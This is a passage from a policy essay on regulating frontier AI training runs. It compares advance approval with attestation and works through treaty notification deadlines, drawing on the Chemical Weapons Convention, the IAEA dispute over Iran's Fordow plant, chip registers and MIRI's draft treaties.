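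Shavell's other two conditions are less favourable to advance approval. Developers know more than officials about their own models, and administrative cost depends on the threshold. Reviewing 50 runs a year would cost little compared with the possible harm, but reviewing 25,000 would mean spending most of the effort on models that could never cause a disaster.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, 1990) argues that when companies are unsure how much care a court will demand, liability alone can lead them to take too little care or too much. A safety rule can correct this, but if liability also applies, the rule should be less strict than it would be on its own. AI developers face a great deal of this uncertainty because courts have decided few cases about harm from advanced models. The argument supports modest requirements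 before a training run, combined with liability for harm that follows.

Attestation differs from liability because an officer who attests falsely, or a company that exceeds a compute limit, can face a penalty even if the model never hurts anyone. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) distinguishes between preventing an act, punishing the act and punishing the harm it causes. Advance approval prevents a run, and attestations help authorities punish a forbidden one. Attestations therefore avoid part of the problem with liability, because a fine for an illegal run can be small enough for the company to pay.

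### Who can afford the rules?

Critics argue that advance approval protects the largest companies from competition. They have a point, because many compliance costs don't depend on the size of the run. Paperwork costing $50,000 is 0.3% of the chip rental for a run just above 10²⁵ FLOP, but almost three times the rental for one just above 10²² FLOP. Erben and colleagues also warn that low thresholds could keep smaller developers and research institutions out of the market.

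Delays also hurt start-ups more than large companies. A company with 100,000 chips can use them for other work while it waits. A start-up that has reserved 512 chips for five days may have to pay for them to sit idle or lose the booking if approval comes late. Large companies can also afford staff who know the reviewers and what they want to see. If officials must also approve each training technique, as under MIRI's whitelist, established companies could lobby for their own methods and against a newcomer's.

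A high threshold spares small companies most of this burden, but it does not help a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. A month's delay or an unexplained refusal could decide whether that company succeeds, so it would benefit most from deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. Under attestation it could start training at once, but a ban on the finished model could ruin it, while a larger rival could absorb the loss and train another.

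Attestations also have critics, who expect them to become routine paperwork. The risk is greatest when the questions never change, because an officer who has signed the same sentence for eight quarters may stop asking her engineers whether it is still true. Gujarat's yearly audits show that reports can be filed regularly and still be inaccurate.

An authority can make the routine harder to maintain by changing some questions each quarter and checking a random sample of the answers. Fully checking 12 runs a year at the scale of the 80-day example would cost about $26 million in compute at the assumed rental price, roughly 35 times what 15 companies would spend on the forms. A government that adopted attestations to save money would be tempted to cut these checks first.

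## How would pre-run filings fit with treaty notification duties?

A developer files its certificate with its own government, which must then inform the treaty body. Government officials need time to read the filing and may not want to pass on everything in it. No AI treaty has had to settle the details, but states have exchanged similar notices about chemicals, nuclear plants and missiles for decades.

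### The chemical weapons calendar

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets states use some of the same chemicals for medicine, research and industry. States report these lawful activities to the convention's treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), before and after they happen.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the deadlines for Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses but could also go into weapons. A state must declare the coming year's activities at least 60 days before the year begins, and the past year's activities within 90 days after it ends. If a plant plans additional activity after the annual declaration, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts.

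The forecast gives the amount of each chemical that a site's operator expects to produce, process or consume, along with the timing and purpose. The later declaration gives the actual amounts, so inspectors can compare the two and ask about any differences. Inspectors give the state at least 48 hours' notice, and the OPCW must choose sites so that nobody can predict exactly when an inspection will come.

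Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, and has longer deadlines. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state must describe a new production facility 180 days before it opens and give the same notice of planned changes to it. The annual forecast is due 90 days before the year begins, as OPCW (2020) confirms. The notice for new facilities gives the state and the OPCW time to agree on inspection procedures, which they must do before production starts. An AI treaty would need a similar notice period if inspectors had to install network taps or power meters.

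National governments collect most of this information from companies, so each company's deadline comes before the state's. The American dates come from BIS's *Guide to Submission of Schedule 2 Forms* and eCFR's *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 1 Declarations, Advance Notifications, Reports, and Amendments*.

| Activity | State must tell the OPCW | Company must tell the US government | Time between |
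|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's activities | By about 31 March | By 28 February | One month |
| Next year's Schedule 2 plans | By 2 November | By 3 September | 60 days |
| Next year's Schedule 1 plans | By 3 October | By 3 September | 30 days |
| Extra Schedule 2 activity | 5 days before | 15 days before | 10 days |
| Schedule 1 import or export | 30 days before | 45 days before | 15 days |
| New Schedule 1 facility | 180 days before | 200 days before | 20 days |

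BIS (2007) explains that the United States spends the first 90 days of each year compiling its declaration of past activities. If companies had the same 90 days to file, a company could file on the last day and leave the government no time to meet its own deadline.

### Notice without permission

At least 30 days before a shipment of Schedule 1 chemicals, both the sending and the receiving state must notify the OPCW. The OPCW does not have to approve the shipment, although either state may require its own licence. Because both governments report the same shipment, neither can easily hide it without the other's help.

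States have made one exception, for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in medical tests. Shipments of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes need notice only by the time of transfer. An AI treaty might benefit from equally narrow exceptions for urgent work, such as retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw.

Missile launches are a simpler case. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. Neither side could veto the other's launch. The notice protected the state that gave it, because the other side might otherwise have mistaken a test for an attack.

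A government has less to gain from announcing a training run than a missile launch. The notice invites scrutiny, and a rival is unlikely to mistake an unannounced run for an attack. An AI treaty could not rely on self-interest as much as the missile agreement did, so it would need a way to find unreported runs.

### Iran, Fordow and the date when a duty begins

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under safeguards agreements with individual states. Code 3.1, a rule in more detailed documents called Subsidiary Arrangements, sets when a state must report a new facility. The rule has had two versions.

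Under the 1976 version of the rule, states normally had to report a facility at least 180 days before it was due to first receive nuclear material, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009). The IAEA found that this left too little time to prepare inspections, so in the early 1990s it changed the rule to require states to report as soon as they decided to build.

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In a letter of 29 March 2007, it said it intended to go back to the old version, according to a legal statement from the IAEA (2009). On 21 September 2009, Iran told the agency in writing that it was building another enrichment plant, according to a later IAEA report (2009). This was Fordow, near Qom.

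In *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei*, Elbaradei told the agency's board that the plant was at an advanced stage of construction and that Iran planned to start operating it in 2011. If the first nuclear material had arrived in January 2011, the old code would have required notice by July 2010, so Iran's letter would have been more than nine months early. Iran also said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, which made the same letter about two years late under the modified code.

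The dispute was therefore over whether Iran could drop the modified code on its own. Iran's best argument was that the safeguards agreement, the main legal text, requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a facility. The New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that Iran and the IAEA had made the modified code binding by agreement, so only another agreement between them could change it.

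The IAEA agreed. Its report, quoted in The Washington Note's *IAEA Report on Qom Facility Out*, found that Iran's failure to disclose the facility until September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations, even if Iran had decided to build it when it said it did. An analyst quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom* described the loophole the agency had closed, which let a state build in secret and, if caught, claim that it did not have to report yet.

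The agency's board repeated the finding in a November 2009 resolution, which the UN Security Council (2009) circulated. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. That order settled Iran's duty from then on, but it came three years after Iran's letter.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid part of this dispute by including a sentence that bars any state from changing a filing deadline alone. They would need it because both MIRI drafts leave many details to annexes. Code 3.1 was easy to update because the Subsidiary Arrangements did not need ratification by national legislatures, but Iran then treated the code as easy to abandon.

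The treaty would also have to specify which event triggers the duty to notify. The decision to build a nuclear plant comes early but may leave no trace outside the government. The arrival of nuclear material is easier to observe, but by then the plant is finished. An AI developer may commit chips to a training run only a few days before starting it, so a rule that required notice "as soon as the developer decides" could give the treaty body less than a week. It would be better to require notice at least a fixed period before the start, such as 30 days, and forbid any run that began sooner.

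### Chip registers and notices of transfer

MIRI's draft treaties combine advance notice with after-the-fact reporting in their rules for hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, both require each state to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days after the treaty takes effect and to update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. A state must also give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad.

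The register works like a periodic attestation, so by itself it would miss chips that move between filings. Suppose a state files registers on 1 April and 30 June, and both accurately place 512 H100 chips at the same site. The chips could leave on 2 April and return on 29 June. At the speed in the earlier example, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those 88 days, which is above the threshold for the drafts' ban.

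The transfer notice closes this gap because moving the chips without notice is a violation in itself. The notices also let the treaty body check each new register against the last:

new total = old total + new chips + arrivals − departures − certified destructions.

If a state had 20,000 chips, installed 2,000 new ones, sent 512 abroad and destroyed 88, its next register should show 21,400. A broken chip stays in the count until the treaty body certifies its destruction, so a state cannot explain a shortfall by saying some chips failed.

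Under the book's draft, a transfer cannot go ahead after the notice unless the treaty body has had the chance to observe it. Scher and colleagues' draft also requires the treaty body to approve it. Both allow emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notice as soon as practicable and verification afterwards. A state that wanted to hide a transfer could call it an emergency, so the treaty body should ask for evidence of the danger and check the chips' serial numbers when they arrive.

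A pre-run certificate would be more useful if it listed the chips' serial numbers. The treaty body could then check whether the chips were in the register and whether another developer had claimed them for the same weeks.

### One run from the company to the treaty body

Suppose a treaty allows frontier runs with approval, borrows the chemical treaty's annual deadlines, and requires states to give 30 days' notice of each run. The developer again plans to use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP between 1 April and 20 June, but halfway through the run it wants to use 4 × 10²⁵ instead. The time limits for reviews, amendments and close-out reports are invented for this example.

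| Date | What happens | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Company lists the runs it expects next year | Authority needs 60 days to compile a forecast |
| 2 November | State sends its forecast to the treaty body | 60 days before the year begins |
| 1 February | Company files its certificate for this run | Authority needs 28 days to review it |
| 1 March | Authority approves the run provisionally and notifies the treaty body | Notice is due by 2 March |
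| 31 March | Treaty body approves the run | It has 30 days to answer |
| 1 April | Run starts | Both approvals are in place |
| 26 May | Company applies to use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 days before it reaches the approved limit |
| 5 June | Authority forwards the amendment | Treaty body needs 15 days |
| 20 June | Treaty body accepts the amendment | Otherwise the run stops here |
| 17 July | Run ends | The extra 10²⁵ FLOP took 27 days |
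| 31 July | Company files its close-out report | 14 days after the end |
| 16 August | State sends its close-out notice | 30 days after the end |
| 28 February | Company attests to all runs in the past year | Authority needs a month to compile them |
| 31 March | State declares the past year's runs | 90 days after the year ended |

The company's deadline follows from simple addition. If C is the number of days before the start by which the company must file, S the number by which the state must notify the treaty body, and R the time the authority needs for its review, then

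C = S + R.

Here C is 30 + 28, or 58 days, and the company files one day early. For Schedule 1 shipments, the American rule leaves 15 days for R.

If the law gave the company the same 30-day deadline as the state, the company could lawfully file on 2 March. The authority would then have to forward the certificate that day without reading it, or break the treaty by sending it late. If the company had an earlier deadline but missed it and filed on 20 February, a full review would last until 20 March, and the run could not begin before 19 April.

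When an American exporter gives notice of a Schedule 1 chemical shipment, the government replies with the earliest date the goods may leave, according to BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*. An AI authority could likewise tell a company the earliest date its training run may start, since the company might overlook the treaty body's 30-day notice period.

The September forecast would probably be the least accurate filing. A chemical plant tends to make similar products each year, but an AI developer that had not settled its next model's design by September might only be able to say that it expected one or two large runs in the spring. Most runs would therefore need separate notices.

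The chemical rules treat some additions as new plans. Under *15 C.F.R. § 713.4*, a company must declare in advance if a previously undeclared plant on its site will handle more than the threshold amount of a Schedule 2 chemical. But states then have to give only five days' notice, which would not be enough time for an authority to review training code. An AI treaty could require only short notice for changes that don't affect the model or its budget, such as moving the start by a week, and keep the 30 days for new runs.

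### Two approvals for one run

National approval comes first in the timeline, so the treaty body sees only applications that the developer's own government supports, but the developer waits through two reviews, one after the other. If the developer sent the certificate to both at once, C would fall from 58 days to 30. The treaty body would waste some work on runs that the national authority later refused. Even if that happened to one application in ten, saving the others four weeks would probably be worth it.

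The American rules for new Schedule 1 facilities already allow a similar overlap. A company must file 200 days before production begins, and BIS counts the facility as approved unless it objects within 30 days. BIS can therefore object until 170 days before production, but the United States must notify the OPCW 180 days before. As a result, the United States may notify the OPCW of a facility that it later refuses. This does little harm because the notice doesn't give the company the right to produce anything.

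A mismatch between the national permit and the treaty body's decision could matter more for training runs. If the permit took effect at once and the treaty body then refused the run, the company would hold a valid domestic permit for a run its government had promised to prevent. It might start the run or sue for compensation. The permit should therefore state that it takes effect only when the treaty body approves the run. It should also lapse if the treaty body later orders a pause, because otherwise the government would need a separate legal power to stop the chips.

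### When the thresholds differ

A government cannot pass on information that its own law doesn't let it collect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the compute thresholds in proposed AI treaties, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, with others at 10²³ and 10²⁴. The European threshold equals the highest of these, and the revoked American one was ten times higher. If a treaty covered runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a country's law covered only those above 10²⁶, the country's authority would not be told about the 3 × 10²⁵ run in the timeline.

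The OPCW tries to find such gaps before they cause a breach. OPCW (2021) checks whether each member's laws enable it to provide the information the convention requires. An AI treaty body could review national filing laws in the same way before any state had a large run to report.

National law also has to reflect changes to the treaty's threshold. Both MIRI drafts let the head of the treaty body change FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A legislature could hardly amend a statute in that time. National law could refer to "the threshold currently in force under the treaty" and give developers a few days to report runs newly covered by a change.

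Counting rules can also create a hidden difference. The drafts count either the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Under that rule, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 32-bit arithmetic could count as 1.2 × 10²⁵. A country that counted each operation once would place the same run below a 10²⁵ threshold. The certificate should state the number format so the authority can convert the figure.

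Two thresholds in one treaty can be useful if the lower one requires less. For the most closely controlled Schedule 2 chemicals, a site must declare anything above 1 kilogram, but routine inspections apply only above 10 kilograms. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) says that declaration thresholds are generally one-tenth of inspection thresholds. An AI treaty could similarly require notice at 10²⁴ FLOP and approval at 10²⁵. The treaty body would then know about a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and could monitor whether it grew.

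Under the chemical treaty, a site also stays on the list if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years. An AI treaty could list developers on the same basis, which would extend the Commerce Department's proposed seven quarterly confirmations to three years.

### A run in several countries

A developer can split a run among data centres in different countries. Suppose an American company does 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the example run on chips in the United States and 9 × 10²⁴ each in Norway and Japan. If each government counted only the chips within its borders, the United States would report a run less than half its true size, and the other two would report nothing under a threshold of 10²⁵. If the run were split equally among four countries, none of them would report it.

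MIRI's drafts require each state to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". A court could read this as covering a state's own companies wherever they train, or anyone who uses chips on its territory. The treaty should explicitly cover both.

The rule for Schedule 1 shipments suggests how to connect the reports. Every state with chips in the run would report its own share and the run's total under a shared run number. The treaty body could add up the shares and compare the sum with the total to see if a state had failed to report. The shared number would also keep it from counting three reports about one run as three runs.

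The developer would have to file early enough for the slowest national review. If the United States needed 28 days, Norway 20 and Japan 40, the first certificate would be due 70 days before the start. Participating governments could shorten the lead time by letting one authority examine the code while the others checked only the chips and sites in their own countries.

A company might also put some of its chips in a country outside the treaty. The MIRI drafts are meant to keep chips out of such countries altogether. If that failed, the company's home government would need the power to punish it for what it did abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for this. OPCW (2004) lists penal laws that cover a state's nationals abroad among the measures members must enact.

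### What other governments get to see

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what its treaty body, the OPCW, passes on to members. A member can ask for the list of Schedule 2 sites in other countries, with their owners, addresses, main activities and the chemicals they handle. The OPCW does not have to supply each site's production volume, production capacity or declared purposes. Its inspectors check the declared figures on site, so other governments do not need every figure themselves.

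An AI treaty could divide the certificate's contents in a similar way. The national authority might see everything. The treaty body would receive the FLOP budget, sites and dates, and could inspect the code at the developer's premises. Other governments would get the developer's name, the location, the dates and a compute range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They need at least a range because the size of the run determines whether it is lawful.

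The book's version of MIRI's treaty normally keeps declared runs confidential, but Scher and colleagues would have the treaty body share information about those runs with the United States and China, to help both countries verify them independently. Other governments would learn nothing comparable about American or Chinese runs. That imbalance would be hard to defend to a country such as France or South Korea, which would find it easier to accept a rule giving every member the same limited list.

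A government that removes details from a certificate before forwarding it should say so. Otherwise, the treaty body could not tell whether missing details, such as the network connections, were left out by the company or deleted by an official. The government could attach a hash of the full certificate so that inspectors could later confirm they were looking at the original.

### When a government can say that it did not know

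Suppose the developer files its certificate on 1 February and the authority takes no action on it. On 1 May, another country's satellites show that the chips are running. The authority's receipt proves that the state knew about the planned run three months earlier. The state's notice was due on 2 March, so it has been in breach since then, even though the developer followed every rule.

If the country collects only quarterly attestations, the government can say on 1 May that it has heard nothing about a run and will learn what happened from April to June when the attestations arrive on 31 July. That may well be true. With annual attestations, it could give the same answer until the following January.

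Whether a state can plead ignorance of a run depends on how the treaty words the duty. Under the MIRI drafts, a state must report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, with no exception for runs it does not know about. Separately, if it later discovers a run above a threshold, it must report and halt it. A country that relied on attestations would probably break the first duty whenever a company started a covered run, because it would have no regular way to report the run in time. An attestation system therefore fits the drafts only alongside some form of advance filing.

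Governments will not want to answer for every company that deceives them, so negotiators might soften the first duty by requiring a state to report only the runs it "knows of". That would reward governments for knowing less, because one that wanted a national champion to finish a run quietly could collect filings once a year and ask no questions in between. The treaty can prevent this by requiring each state to collect certificates before runs begin, so that failing to set up the system is itself a breach.

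The office that receives filings may also not be the part of government that learns of a run. If an intelligence service finds an unreported run on 1 May, the state has discovered it, whether or not anyone has told the AI authority. Scher and colleagues cover this by applying the duty to runs that a state discovers through its own verification efforts "or otherwise". But outsiders would find it difficult to prove what an intelligence service knew, whereas a filed certificate has a date and a recipient.

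The certificate is useful evidence only if the authority cannot suppress it. When a company files, the system could automatically send the treaty body a receipt number and a hash of the document, neither of which would reveal anything about the run. If no notice followed within 28 days, the treaty body would ask the government whether it had refused the application or was still considering it. The company would keep a copy of the receipt, which would protect its officer if the government later claimed she had never filed.

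Receiving a certificate early also obliges the government to act on anything suspicious in it. If the authority forwarded a certificate without comment even though the stated number of chips could not do the declared amount of training, other states could reasonably ask whether it had helped to deceive them. A government that was unsure could note its doubts when forwarding the filing, and so meet the deadline without vouching for the figures.

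### Military and other government runs

The certificates described so far depend on a company officer who could be prosecuted for signing a false one. A defence ministry training a model in its own data centre has no such person. If an official signed, the only prosecutor able to charge her would usually work for the government that ordered the run.

The chemical convention has no general exemption for defence work. States may make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for "protective purposes", such as testing gas masks, but they must specifically identify any separate facility that does so. They must also declare the production methods used there, which they need not do for a comparable medical facility. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from declarations and inspections, but the exemption does not cover work for protective purposes. US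 regulations forbid companies to produce Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, so no company certifies that work.

Governments would probably resist rules for AI as strict as those in the chemical treaty. That treaty leaves armed forces only defensive uses, which need small quantities, while most armed forces expect AI to be useful in many kinds of operations. Governments would also worry that revealing where their chips are could expose them to attack. Iran gave a similar reason for Fordow, saying the site would protect its nuclear activities against attack. The concern is realistic under MIRI's proposal, because Scher and colleagues want chips in known, consolidated sites partly so that other states could disable them if a country tried to build superintelligence.

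Both MIRI drafts cover runs by the state itself. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, American inspectors would have to approve Chinese military runs on site, and vice versa. The book's draft is more flexible about hardware checks, letting the treaty body adapt its methods to a cluster's importance for national security. A workable compromise might keep the same deadlines and FLOP limits for military runs but show inspectors less. The notice would give the site, dates and compute budget, and the ministry would lodge hashes of the code and data in case a dispute later justified inspecting the originals.

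Someone should still certify a government's own training run. The head of the agency that controls the chips could do this, and the foreign ministry could send the notice as a formal statement by the state. A contractor that trained the model for the military should file its own certificate with officials with the necessary clearance, so that a secret contract does not remove its duty to report. These signatures would do little to deter a government that had decided to cheat. But if other states discovered an undeclared military run, the government could not blame a company or wait for an attestation, because it had known about the run since ordering it.
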